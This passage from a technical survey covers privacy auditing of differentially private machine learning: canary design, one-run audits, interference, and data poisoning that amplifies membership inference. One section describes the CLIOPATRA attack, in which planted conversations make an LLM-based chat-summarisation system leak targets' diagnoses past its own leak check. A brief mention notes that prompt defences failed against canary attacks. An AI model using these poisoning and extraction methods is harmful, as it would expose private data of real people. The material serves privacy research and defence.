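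The choice of score may explain part of this, because the highest loss depends only on the image the model learned worst and doesn't accumulate evidence from the other 499. The number of models also sets a limit. With 200 models on each side, exact confidence intervals can't certify an epsilon above about 4 even if the attack never makes a mistake, which is only 0.008 per record in a group of 500. Certifying a larger epsilon takes exponentially more runs, so very large groups are a poor way to measure the leakage of single records.

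The figure of 3.54 depends on two common shortcuts. Modi and colleagues chose the detection threshold on the same models they used to measure its success, and they assumed that the error rates follow the pattern of Gaussian noise. When they chose the threshold on separate models and dropped the Gaussian assumption, the result fell to between 0 and 0.70, depending on how they divided the models.

### Many tests in one training run

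Thomas Steinke, Milad Nasr and Matthew Jagielski introduced a different use of many canaries in 2023. In a one-run audit, each canary is its own test of membership. Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, describe the steps:

1. The auditor prepares a set of canaries, for instance 1,000, and adds a random half of them to the training data.
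2. The operator trains one model.
3. The auditor computes a score for every canary, usually from the model's loss on it.
4. The auditor guesses "included" for the canaries with the best scores and "excluded" for those with the worst, and makes no guess about the rest.
5. The auditor finds the largest epsilon that the number of correct guesses rules out.

If we ignore $\delta$, differential privacy limits the chance that a guess is right to $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. An auditor who gets 70 of 100 guesses right can conclude with 95% confidence that $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.47. If all 100 are right, the lower bound is 3.5, and the auditor would need more guesses to raise it.

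The $m^2$ penalty doesn't apply, because each guess concerns one record and the result is a lower bound for single records. Adding canaries makes the measurement more precise, but it doesn't make any of them easier to detect and can make them harder to detect. In a one-run audit with 500 mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, Modi and colleagues obtained a lower bound of 0.20, compared with 0.73 from repeated training with a single image.

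### Why canaries interfere

Suppose an auditor prepares many similar pictures of a 7, all labeled "1", and includes half of them in the training data. The model may learn the wrong label from the included pictures and apply it to the excluded ones too. Both halves then have low loss, so the auditor can't tell them apart. When one canary changes another's score in this way, it is called interference.

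Liu and Xiong (2025), in *UniAud*, observed the effect with ordinary CIFAR-10 images as canaries, where the lower bound fell as they added more. With mislabelled images, the bound tended to rise, but unevenly. They also point out that scoring creates its own dependence, because the auditor ranks the canaries against each other even though some are harder to learn than others.

They address this by using random inputs with random labels, so that learning one canary doesn't help the model with the next. The model trains on all of them. For each canary, the auditor compares the loss on its training label with the loss on a fresh random label for the same input, which removes the need for a ranking. Liu and Xiong report that one training run then matches the best audits that use thousands of runs. This version is a good test of whether the training code is private, but it doesn't measure how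 much a model trained on real data leaks, because the canaries make up the entire training set.

Interference isn't the only reason for low results. In *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that earlier one-run methods left a gap between the audited epsilon and the proved bound even for simple Gaussian noise, where that bound is known to be exact. They attribute the gap to how those methods convert guesses into an epsilon. An auditor who reports only the most confident guesses is selecting the extremes of a sample, and Xiang and colleagues got tight results by accounting for this selection in the statistics. Their correction works with any set of canaries, so an auditor could combine it with better canaries.

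### Optimised sets of canaries

Boglioni and colleagues optimise the pixels of all 1,000 canaries together. In each round, they include a random half, train a small ordinary model without privacy noise, and compute the loss on the included canaries minus the loss on the excluded ones. They then compute a metagradient, which measures how this difference would change with each canary's pixels, traced through the whole training process. After many rounds, the canaries are easy to memorise but hard for a model that hasn't seen them to classify correctly.

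These canaries also worked on larger models with private training. On CIFAR-10 with a proved epsilon of 8, the average lower bound was 0.73 with the optimised canaries, 0.41 with random training images and 0.23 with mislabelled ones. The optimised canaries raised it to 1.21 on a model first trained on public images. These figures come from a variant in which the auditor includes one canary from each pair and guesses which one was included. At a proved epsilon of 1, the optimised canaries detected no leakage on CIFAR-10 without the earlier training on public images.

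Metagradient canaries don't explicitly avoid interference, and they are expensive to make. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, address both problems with a method called IBIS. It starts from influence functions, which estimate how a model would change without a given training record. Let $I(z, z')$ be the estimated effect of record $z'$ on the score of record $z$. IBIS takes the 10,000 training images with the greatest effect on their own scores, then builds a set of 1,000 by repeatedly adding the image with the highest ratio

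$$\frac{I(z,z)}{\max_{z'} I(z,z')},$$

where $z'$ ranges over the canaries already in the set. A high ratio means that the canary's own presence affects its score much more than any of the others does.

IBIS then adjusts the pixels to make the canaries easier to detect, while penalizing pairs whose embeddings point in similar directions. Dagréou and colleagues derived this penalty from least-squares regression, a simple case they solved exactly. There, including a canary with features $x_1$ changes the loss on one with features $x_2$ by an amount proportional to $x_1^\top K^{-1} x_2$, where $K$ depends only on the other training data. If this product is zero, the first canary has no effect on the second. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the penalty cut the measured interference by about a factor of ten and raised the detection rate from 11% to 31%, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

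The table shows their comparison on CIFAR-10. The detection rates are for ordinary training, again at a 5% false positive rate, and the lower bounds are for DP-SGD.

| Canaries | Detection rate | Lower bound at proved epsilon 10 | Lower bound at proved epsilon 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBIS | 31% | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| Metagradient | 15% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mislabelled images | 22% | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Random training images | 5% | 0.21 | 0.08 |

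IBIS clearly outperforms metagradient canaries for ordinary training, but for DP-SGD the difference is within the variation between runs. The larger gain is in speed, since making an IBIS set for CIFAR-10 took 1.2 hours instead of the 96 to 120 that Boglioni and colleagues reported. Repeated training is still the stronger method. With one optimised canary and 1,288 training runs, Dagréou and colleagues reached a detection rate of 72%, but this took about 170 GPU-hours, compared with 1.3 for IBIS.

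### What private prediction would need

PATE would suit a one-run audit in some respects. Canaries in different teachers can't interfere with each other during training, because each teacher learns only from its own data. The auditor would also use the real answers from one set of trained teachers, so they wouldn't need to model the votes statistically or assume that answers are independent.

The canaries would still interfere with each other in the vote. If two of them push the same queries towards the same label, the answers show only their combined effect. Each canary therefore needs its own pattern of affected queries, which the auditor can look for in the released labels.

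Existing canary designs aren't built for audits limited to natural queries. IBIS and the metagradient method both judge a canary by the model's loss on the canary itself, which an auditor in this setting can't measure. Boglioni and colleagues also look for canaries that a model can learn only by memorising them, whereas an audit on natural queries needs records that change the answers to other questions. An auditor might be able to adapt the influence calculation in IBIS to estimate each candidate's effect on the contested natural queries, then choose records with large effects that overlap little.

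In Private-kNN, it is hard to make several poisoned records both strong and easy to tell apart. A single poisoned record is strongest near the average query, but several records placed there would vote on the same queries. Spreading them out would reduce the number of queries each one votes on.

Even a well-separated set of canaries can't make up for weak poison. If a canary always changes its teacher's vote on fifty contested queries, and each changed vote leaks 0.0018, the auditor can guess its presence correctly at most about 56% of the time, and roughly 190 guesses would be enough to distinguish this from chance. If the canary changes the vote only 1% of the time, the success rate falls to 50.06%, and the auditor would need nearly two million guesses. With one canary per teacher, a PATE training run allows at most 250 guesses.

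## Can poisoning expose other people's records?

An attacker who can add a few records to a training set can make another person's record much easier to detect. Here the attacker wants to know whether a real person's record $z$ is in the training data, which contains the poison $P$ whether or not $z$ is there.

### Making a record the tie-breaker

The poison has to increase how much $z$ changes the model. Tramèr and colleagues call this the record's influence and distinguish it from memorisation. Adding correct copies of $z$ would increase memorisation without helping the attacker.

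A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a question the majority label among the $k$ closest training records, shows how far an attacker can raise influence. Suppose $k = 5$, and $z$ is a picture with the correct label "ship". The attacker adds five records:

- two copies of the picture labelled "ship";
- two copies labelled "car";
- a slightly different picture, also labelled "car", which is closer to the original than anything else in the data.

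The attacker then asks for the label of the original picture. If $z$ is in the data, the five nearest neighbours are $z$ and the four copies, and "ship" wins by three votes to two. If $z$ is absent, the slightly different picture takes the fifth place and "car" wins by three to two. The attacker can therefore tell with certainty from a single answer whether $z$ is in the data. The same construction works for any odd $k$, with $k-1$ copies split evenly between the two labels.

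Some records are undetectable without poisoning. If a record lies in the middle of a dense cluster with the same label, removing it changes none of the system's answers, so an attacker who only asks questions can only guess whether it is present. The poisoning construction exposes such a record as reliably as any other.

Noise takes away most of this advantage. Suppose a two-label vote has 201 voters, and noise of standard deviation 30 is added to each count, as in the audit of Private-kNN on images. Even if the attacker has made $z$'s vote a perfect tie-breaker, the system releases the correct label with probability 50.9% when $z$ votes and 49.1% when it doesn't. The attacker would have to repeat the question many times to tell whether $z$ voted.

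### Mislabelled copies in neural networks

Neural network training is too random for one record to determine an answer every time. Tramèr and colleagues instead relied on outliers being the easiest records to detect, because a model usually misclassifies an outlier it wasn't trained on. The attacker can't alter $z$, but can make it look like an outlier by adding copies of it, all with the same wrong label.

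They tested this with 250 random CIFAR-10 images as targets. They trained 128 models, each on a random half of the dataset plus between 1 and 16 mislabelled copies of every target. To attack one model, they used the others to learn how the loss on each target changes when the target is in the training data. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, one copy per target multiplied the true-positive rate by 1.75. Eight copies per target, each set about 0.03% of the training set, raised it from 7% to 59%. To identify half the members, an attacker would wrongly flag 24% of non-members without poisoning and 0.05% with it.

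For one picture of a ship, models trained without poison had 99.99% to 100% confidence in the correct label if they had seen the picture and 99.98% to 100% if they had not, so the two groups were nearly indistinguishable. With 16 mislabelled copies of the picture in the training data, confidence ranged from 0.4% to 28.5% for models that had also seen the correctly labelled original and from 0% to 2.4% for those that had not. The poison lowered confidence in both groups, but more so in the models that had not seen the original.

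Most of the gain came from records that had seemed safe. For the 5% of images that were easiest to detect, poison made little difference because the true-positive rate was already 73%. For the 5% that were hardest to detect, four copies raised the rate from 0.1%, which is no better than guessing, to 43%. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that audits that use typical records as canaries may underestimate how much most people's records could leak under a small poisoning attack. The attacker also doesn't need the exact record. When the attacker had only a similar picture, such as the same object from another angle, the true-positive rate fell by a factor of less than 1.6.

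### What it costs to attack many people

The poison worked only on the records it targeted. Tramèr and colleagues attacked all 250 targets at once, with up to 4,000 mislabelled images in total, and the other images leaked no more than before. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports similarly narrow effects in models that read labelled table rows when making a prediction. One mislabelled copy of a row often changed the answer for that row but hardly affected the others.

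To target everyone's records at once, Tramèr and colleagues assumed a much more powerful attacker, such as one of two hospitals that train a model together. The attacker supplied half of the training data, 12,500 ordinary images all labelled as the same class. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this raised the attack's true-positive rate on the other party's 12,500 images from 9% to 16%.

That is one poisoned image for every image under attack, and a gain of 7 percentage points. In the targeted experiment, one mislabelled copy per target raised the rate by 5 points, from 7% to about 12%. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that attacking everyone takes about as many poisoned images per person as attacking people individually, for a similar gain.

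Attacks on a single class have more mixed results. In *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022) added more pictures from the target class to the training data, labelled as other classes. General features of the class then no longer predict the label, so the model has to learn details of individual pictures. On CIFAR-10, they used 1,000 poisoned images against a class with 1,000 training images. The average score of a simple membership attack on one type of network rose from 0.60 to 0.93 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But the attack still made few confident detections. At a false-positive rate of 1%, its true-positive rate rose only from 1.1% to 7.4%.

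With a tenth as many poisoned images (100), the attack still achieved a third of the gain in the average score. Chen and colleagues also tried poisoned images with correct labels and barely visible changes to the pixels. These worked when the victim left most of a public, pretrained network unchanged, but had almost no effect when the victim retrained the whole network.

Tramèr and colleagues found a more efficient way to expose many records in support vector machines. These classifiers draw a boundary between two classes that depends only on certain training records, called support vectors, and anyone who can inspect the model can read those records directly. Adding 200 mislabelled images to 2,000 clean clothing images raised the number of clean images that served as support vectors in a linear model from 121 to 512, or about two more for each poisoned image. The attack requires access to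 the model itself, which private prediction is designed to prevent.

Attackers can also interfere with training in other ways. In federated learning, several parties train a model together without pooling their data. *Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest party can send in updates computed from mislabelled copies of its target. In *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), the attacker publishes a tampered model for others to train further. On one text dataset, this raised the true-positive rate from almost 0% to 87% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The attacker still had to choose the target records in advance.

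### Poison that hides leakage

Poisoning can also make leakage harder to measure. When Tramèr and colleagues gave four copies of a target four different wrong labels, the attack did worse at low false-positive rates than with no poisoning. The model learned to spread its prediction almost evenly across the classes, and adding the correctly labelled original barely changed the prediction.

Too much poison has a similar effect when the attacker sees only labels, as in a noisy vote. In *Chameleon*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2023) found that existing label-only attacks on CIFAR-10 detected about 1% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is no better than guessing. Adding a fixed number of mislabelled copies, as Tramèr and colleagues did, reduced detection to 0%, because the models gave the wrong label whether or not they had trained on the target. The copies still changed the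 models' confidence, but this attacker couldn't see it.

Chameleon adjusts the amount of poison to each target. The attacker trains models without the target and adds mislabelled copies of it one at a time until those models start to misclassify it. A model that did train on the target will often still classify it correctly, much like the tie-breaker in the nearest-neighbour example. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed an average of 1.4 copies per target and detected 22.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 8.1% for the best fixed number of copies. An auditor who tried only one large number of copies could therefore miss leakage that a smaller number would have revealed.

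Correctly labelled copies can unintentionally hide a record. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) added slightly altered versions of CIFAR-10 images to the training data. For the most exposed images, eight such versions cut the attacker's advantage from 0.55 to 0.11, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Records with conflicting labels raised the advantage by 0.24, which supports the earlier results on mislabelling. Even when copies hide the exact record, its content may still be exposed. In related experiments on news articles, it was clear that the models had trained on some version of a text, even when the exact version being tested was absent.

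*What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who wants membership tests to give wrong answers, for instance to support a baseless copyright claim. In the paper, a text counts as a member if the training data contains a sufficiently similar text, such as one that shares a run of seven tokens (words or pieces of words). The attacker replaces some training texts without changing which texts count as members. Replacing one text was enough to make a member look like a non-member, but making a non-member look like a member took ten replacements. On one dataset, the score of the most accurate of five tests fell from 0.647 to 0.089, where 0.5 is guessing.

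They also prove that an accurate test is especially vulnerable to this attack. Let $A$ be the difference between the average scores that a test gives to members and to non-members. Then

$$A_{\text{clean}} + A_{\text{poisoned}} \le \delta^* ,$$

where $\delta^*$ measures how imperfectly the poison imitates the effect of the texts that the attacker wants the test to detect or miss. If the imitation is perfect, $\delta^*$ is zero, and a test that separates members from non-members well on clean data must get them equally wrong on poisoned data.

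The information is still present at a score of 0.089, because anyone who knew about the poison could reverse the test's answers and score 0.911. The attack works on someone who trusts the test without knowing what else is in the training data. An auditor who builds both training sets is in a better position, because they know what the poison is and that it is identical in both.

### Private facts in summaries of user chats

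Poisoning can also expose a record's contents. An example is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use its AI assistant, Claude. Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, uses language models to remove personal details from conversations, group similar conversations, summarise each group and check the summaries for leaks. These safeguards do not provide a formal privacy guarantee.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the system. They mixed invented medical conversations with 1,000 real ones from a public collection, then planted conversations designed to make a target's diagnosis appear in a summary. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and guessed the diagnosis only when a summary seemed to contain it.

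With Qwen models running the system, the attacker named a disease for about 65% of the targets and was right 98% of the time. With Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attacker named a disease for 17% and was always right. Guesses based on the known facts alone were right for 20% to 24% of the same people. In a further test, the attacker extracted a disease from 163 summaries. The system's own check for leaks flagged none of these summaries and gave more than half of them its best privacy rating.

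The attack succeeded less often when the system processed more conversations. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the Claude version leaked 26% of the diagnoses among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Clio is meant to run on millions of conversations. The few diagnoses extracted from the 100,000 conversations were still all correct.

Passive testing had made Clio look much safer. Urania's developers, who built a similar system with differential privacy, had tried to tell whether a particular conversation was among those Clio summarised. Their attack mostly failed, even though it assumed the attacker knew every other conversation. Annamalai and colleagues assumed the attacker knew much less but could plant conversations.

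Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic, which acknowledged the overall risk, commented on how feasible such an attack would be, and described protections it was exploring. Anthropic later gave outside researchers access in a pilot programme and commissioned an independent privacy audit, in which the testers could not re-identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit doesn't rule out their attack, because it did not consider outside researchers, or people they know, who plant conversations and then read the summaries.

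### Why differential privacy still protects the target

The two possible training sets differ only in $z$, so the ordinary one-record guarantee applies no matter how many poisoned records $P$ contains. Poisoning can move the actual leakage of $z$ closer to the proved bound, but not past it. If we ignore $\delta$, the 59% that Tramèr and colleagues reached with eight copies would be impossible for any system with an epsilon below about 6.4.

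In experiments with private training, poisoning achieved much less than the privacy guarantee allows. At an epsilon of 4, Chameleon detected no members at a false-positive rate of 1%, though the guarantee allows a detection rate of up to 55%. The noise also cut the model's accuracy from 84% to 49%. Even at an epsilon of 100, which provides almost no guaranteed privacy, the detection rate fell from 22.6% to 6.1%. This shows that the noise disrupts this particular attack, and a better one might detect more. When Chen and colleagues trained with an epsilon of about 3, their poison raised the average attack score only from 0.518 to 0.533 on the network where the score had previously reached 0.93.

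Informal limits on a record's influence are less dependable. Tramèr and colleagues capped the loss that any one record could contribute during training. With a moderate cap, the targeted attack became weaker when it used more than one mislabelled copy per target, but the attack that used half the training data worked as well as before.

In PATE, poison could also increase $z$'s leakage through the other teachers' votes by turning a unanimous query into a contested one. The general bound would still hold, but the data-dependent bound would rise with the disagreement. An operator who estimated the privacy loss on clean data might therefore run out of privacy budget much sooner on poisoned data. But to split 200 unanimous teachers 110 to 90, the attacker would have to change 90 votes, and each of those teachers has its own training data.

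### What carries over to natural queries

Tramèr et al. and Chaudhari et al. let the attacker query the target record or something very similar to it. An attacker limited to natural queries could exploit their kind of poison only if a query happened to resemble the target. The results with similar pictures suggest that a close match might be enough, but a single noisy answer would reveal very little. Exposing $z$ through many natural queries would require poison that makes $z$ affect the answers to queries about other things, and none of these experiments produced such poison.

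The attacks show that a system can seem private until someone tries the right poison. This makes it more plausible that the low leakage in the PATE audit partly reflects a weak attack, but it doesn't show that a strong attack exists for natural queries. The leakage of untargeted images didn't change, which suggests that the effects of mislabelled copies are mostly local and is some evidence against an easy strong attack.

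An auditor could still use the method by putting helper records in both training sets to make a canary more influential. The helpers would leave the teachers closely divided on many natural queries, or leave one teacher close to changing its votes. Chadha and colleagues planted only one record at a time, so their audit did not test this. If the helpers' effects are as local as those of mislabelled copies, the auditor would need separate helpers for each group of similar queries.

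## How much does the strength of the attack change an audit's result?

A different attack on the same system can change an audit's result several-fold. Modi and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD at a proved epsilon of 10 and tried several kinds of canary. A mislabelled image gave a lower bound on epsilon of 0.47, while an image designed to stand out from the rest gave 2.93.

This happens because the true epsilon is a maximum over all neighbouring datasets and all tests, and an audit tries only a few of them. Unless the proof itself is loose, an audit falls short of the proved bound for one or more of these reasons:

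- The attack is weak. The same attacker could have used a better record or a better test.
- There are too few trials. The attack works, but the sample is too small to prove how well.
- The attacker's access is restricted. The attacker sees or controls less than the proof assumes.

The first two are shortcomings of the audit, but restricted access can reflect real protection, because an attacker who faces the same restriction in practice may not be able to do better. Limiting an attacker to natural queries is one such restriction.

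### How much a number of trials can prove

Suppose an attack never makes a mistake. The auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it, and the attack classifies every one correctly. The measured false-positive rate is zero, but the true rate could be as high as 0.37% without making 1,000 correct answers in a row surprising. The same margin applies to missed detections. If the auditor allows a 2.5% chance of error for each rate, the result holds with 95% confidence:

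$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{1 - 0.0037}{0.0037} \approx 5.6 .$$

With 1,000 trials on each side, no attack can certify a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ above about 5.6. The limit for $n$ trials per side is about $\ln(n/3.7)$, reached when the attack makes no errors, so running ten times as many trials raises it by only 2.3.

| Error-free trials on each side | Largest epsilon the audit can certify |
|---|---|
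| 200 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 7.9 |
| 100,000 | 10.2 |

Even if the attack never made a mistake, an audit would need about 81,000 trials with the canary and as many without it to certify an epsilon of 10. Modi and colleagues also found that rare detections are weak evidence, however many models are tested. If an attack flags 11 of the models with the canary and one of those without it, the raw ratio suggests an epsilon of 2.4. But the confidence intervals for such small counts overlap, so the certified bound is zero.

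Many auditors get around the limit by assuming that the attack's errors follow the pattern of Gaussian noise. They use the two error rates to estimate how many standard deviations separate the two bell curves,

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1 - \text{FPR}) - \Phi^{-1}(1 - \text{TPR}),$$

and then calculate the epsilon of a Gaussian mechanism with that separation. At $\delta = 10^{-5}$, this turns the 1,000 error-free trials into an epsilon of about 36 instead of 5.6. There is still a ceiling. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, compared 3,000 planted canaries with 3,000 that they left out, and even perfect detection would have given a $\mu$ of only 7.17.

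Modi and colleagues prove that the Gaussian assumption can fail for DP-SGD when training uses random samples of the data, and when the attacker can't see the intermediate models. The table shows how much this assumption and the choice of detection threshold affected the audit's result when they planted a blank image in MNIST at a proved epsilon of 10.

| Calculation | 200 models per side | 500 models per side |
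|---|---|---|
| Gaussian assumption, threshold chosen on the same models | 3.71 | 4.01 |
| Exact intervals, threshold chosen on the same models | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| Exact intervals, half the models set aside to choose the threshold | 0.18 | 0.89 |

With 200 models per side, the same attack gave results that differed by a factor of twenty depending on the method of calculation. The result from the strictest method also rose the most when models were added, which suggests that it was low largely because the sample was small.

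### What the attacker can see and control

Modi and colleagues distinguish attackers by what they can see and what they can plant. An attacker may see the model throughout training or only at the end. The canary they plant may be an ordinary input, such as an image, or a gradient, which directly sets how the canary changes the model's parameters. The standard proof for DP-SGD covers an attacker who sees the model throughout training and plants gradients. In practice, an operator can keep the intermediate models secret and compute all the gradients, which leaves an outsider with only the final model and ordinary inputs.

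Researchers have proved that hiding the intermediate models helps protect the data in some simple learning problems, but the proofs don't cover neural networks in general. Other researchers have constructed special cases where hiding the intermediate models gives no extra protection. Yoon, Jeung and No (2024), in *Adversarial Sample-Based Approach for Tighter Privacy Auditing in Final Model-Only Scenarios*, point out that the large gap in earlier audits of final models might come from the extra protection that hiding provides, or from attackers not using every option they had.

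Restricting what the attacker can see sometimes makes only a modest difference. Xia and colleagues audited a system that adds up a language model's probabilities for each label and picks a label at random, favouring those with high totals. On news articles at a proved epsilon of 1, the audited epsilon was 0.76 when the attacker saw only the released label and 0.94 when the attacker also saw intermediate results.

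Restricted access can also hide programming errors. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, argue that testing a complex program from its final outputs often takes an impractical number of samples and doesn't show where a fault lies. Their tool runs the program on one dataset and records the output of every step that adds noise. It then runs it on a neighbouring dataset and substitutes the recorded outputs. If a part of the program that should depend only on those outputs behaves differently, private data has leaked into it. The tool also measures how much the input to each noisy step changed between the runs and compares this with the program's declared limit. Cebere and colleagues found 13 violations of the promised privacy in 12 open-source libraries.

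### The same guarantee, with rising lower bounds

Past audits of DP-SGD show all three causes. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) used new poisoning attacks to investigate whether DP-SGD protects data better in practice than its proof guarantees. The paper's ClipBKD attack finds the direction in which the training images vary least and plants an image along it. Ordinary images have little influence in that direction, so the planted image's effect is easier to detect. Modi and colleagues used this image to get their result of 2.93 on CIFAR-10.

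Milad Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker more power in *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) and *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023). When the attacker could choose the canary's gradient and watch all of training, the lower bound came close to the proved value. The 2023 audit also needed far fewer training runs, because it used what the auditor knows about the noise instead of treating the system as an unknown procedure.

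Later attacks came close to the bound with less access. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) used the worst starting parameters they could construct, since the proof holds for any starting parameters. At a proved epsilon of 10, their attack gave estimates of 6.48 on MNIST and 4.96 on CIFAR-10. On samples of 1,000 records, the estimates rose to 7.21 and 6.95. Yoon and colleagues object that the attack needs control over the starting parameters, which an outsider may not have.

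Yoon and colleagues used the same canary as others had, a blank image added to the training data, but measured the models' loss on a different image. They made this image by adjusting the blank image's pixels until models trained with and without the canary responded to it as differently as possible. They then measured the leakage on separate models. On MNIST, changing only the test image raised the lower bound on leakage from 4.39 to 4.91. This also matters for private prediction, because the most revealing query need not be about the planted record.

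Modi and colleagues describe a further attack, by Tudor Cebere, Aurélien Bellet and Nicolas Papernot (2025), in which the attacker sees only the final model but still controls the canary's gradient. The attacker first trains a separate model to find the parameter that changes most during training. The canary is then used to change only that parameter, and the attacker measures how far it has moved. Modi and colleagues say this audit is also nearly tight, by which they mean that its lower bound is within about 30% of the proved value.

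The table collects the available results at a proved epsilon of 10.

| Audit | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modi and colleagues | mislabelled image | 2.45 | 0.47 |
| Modi and colleagues | image altered until a model gives it a chosen wrong label | 3.03 | 1.14 |
| Modi and colleagues | ClipBKD image | 3.46 | 2.93 |
| Yoon and colleagues | blank image, also used as the test | 4.39 | – |
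| Yoon and colleagues | blank image, optimised test image | 4.91 | – |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | worst-case starting parameters | 6.48 | 4.96 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | the same, with 1,000 training records | 7.21 | 6.95 |

Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons between studies, which used different networks and numbers of models. Small differences may also be due to chance. A mislabelled CIFAR-10 image gave 0.47 in one experiment by Modi and colleagues and 0.73 in another. Many of these audits also used the statistical shortcuts, so some of the rise over time comes from calculations that give higher results. But the sixfold difference between the mislabelled image and the ClipBKD image on CIFAR-10 comes from a single study that used the same calculation for both.

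### Changing only two sentences

Xia and colleagues provide the cleanest measurement of how much attack strength matters in their audit of embedding-space aggregation, a way of generating text from private examples. The system splits the examples into groups, and a language model answers the user's question once for each group. The system then turns each answer into an embedding of length 1, averages the embeddings, adds Gaussian noise and uses the result to produce the released text.

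The auditor plants a canary in one group and asks a question designed to make the model reply with one sentence if the canary is present and another if it isn't. The further apart the embeddings of these two sentences are, the more the average moves. The greatest possible distance is 2, when the embeddings point in opposite directions, and the proof allows for that case.

Xia and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the two sentences. First, they asked a language model to write sentences that were as different as possible. Second, they used greedy coordinate gradient, a search method that repeatedly swaps words in one sentence to push its embedding away from the other's. Third, they extended this search by optimising each sentence in turn. They repeated this from several starting points and kept the best pair. The table gives the results at a proved epsilon of 8 for two datasets, SAMSum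 (chat conversations) and XSum (news articles).

| How the sentences were chosen | Distance | SAMSum | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| written by a language model | about 1.2 | 4.30 | 3.99 |
| one search | about 1.4 | 5.20 | 4.64 |
| repeated searches in both directions | over 1.5 | 5.61 | 5.35 |

The best sentences raised the SAMSum result by 30% without any change to the system or its noise. The distances explain almost all of the differences between the results. Under the formula for Gaussian noise, a perfect attack would give about 4.4, 5.2 and 5.7 at distances of 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5. The words "Yes" and "No" are only 0.7 apart and would give about 2.4, so an auditor who used them would have reported less than half the result from the best sentences.

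The remaining gap between 5.61 and 8 is harder to interpret. Finding the most distant pair of sentences is computationally intractable in general, and Xia and colleagues regard a distance of about 1.5 as the practical limit. If no two sentences have opposite embeddings, no attacker can reach 8 this way, and part of the gap is real protection. If such a pair exists, the system can leak more than this audit found.

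Private voting avoids the problem because a vote either changes or stays the same. On news articles, with a proved epsilon of 8, the audit that simulated the noise gave a lower bound of 7.88, while one that ran the whole system 10,000 times on each side gave 7.53.

The voting figure depends on the Gaussian calculation and is best read as a test of the noise on the vote counts. A released label may reveal less than the noisy counts do. For example, if an attack on the label has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%, calculating epsilon directly from those rates gives only 1.4, while the Gaussian calculation gives about 8.

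A lower result can also reflect a real change in the system. When Xia and colleagues raised the language model's temperature to 4, which makes its word choices much more random, the voting result at a proved epsilon of 4 fell from 3.93 to 2.63. The model no longer answered the question about the canary reliably. It output "Yes" in 86% of cases when the canary was present and 10% when it was absent.

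Attack strength also determines whether an audit catches errors. The original design of embedding-space aggregation assumed that one record could move the average by at most 1, but with only one group, a record can move it by 2. Xia and colleagues tested this design at a claimed epsilon of 8 and got a lower bound of 12.96, which exposes the error. By the same Gaussian formula, an attack using "Yes" and "No" would have given about 5.2, which is below 8, so the audit would have missed the error.

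### Ordinary records and worst-case records

The choice of planted record matters as much as the choice of test. Choi and colleagues criticise audits that average leakage over randomly chosen records, because a rare record may leak far more than a typical one.

One audit looked for the worst case in systems that put private examples in a prompt by pairing three kinds of canary with three kinds of question. The canaries were random strings of hexadecimal characters, strings of rare words, and false statements, such as a claim that the sun rises in the west. The attacker could enter the canary and see whether the system returned its planted label, ask directly whether the canary was present, or ask about anything unusual without naming the canary.

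The hexadecimal strings worked best overall, but the best question depended on the language model. For most models, asking explicitly about the string and giving it as an input both worked well. For Llama-3.3-70B, giving the string as an input worked better than any other attack, so an auditor who tried only the explicit question would have underestimated the leakage. Choi and colleagues also tested defences that instruct the model not to reveal its prompt. These defences stopped simpler prompt-injection attacks but not the canary attacks.

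A more unusual canary doesn't always make a stronger attack. Mitchell and colleagues studied language models that operators adapt to private data by training a small number of extra parameters. This limited training may be unable to learn a sequence of random tokens, so they had a language model write canaries at a high temperature, which produced unusual but partly coherent text. These canaries were easier to detect than earlier designs. The best level of randomness rose with the number of extra parameters, so a canary that works well on one model may be weak on another.

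### A filter that removes the canaries

For some systems, nobody yet knows whether a low audit result comes from real protection or a weak attack. One example is a filter that Modi and colleagues designed to reduce the leakage audits can measure while keeping the privacy proof intact. During training, the filter scores each record by the largest entry in its gradient, which tends to be high for records that influence the model unusually strongly. After each pass through the data, it discards the five highest-scoring records in every class. Over 100 passes, this removes 8.3% of MNIST and 10% of CIFAR-10.

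The proved epsilon stays the same because each score depends only on the record itself and on a model that is already private. Suppose the canary has one of the five highest scores in its class. The filter removes the canary and four ordinary records from the dataset with the canary. It removes the same four ordinary records and one more from the other dataset. The remaining datasets still differ in one record, so the usual calculation applies to the next step. But that record is now an ordinary one, which is much harder to detect than the canary.

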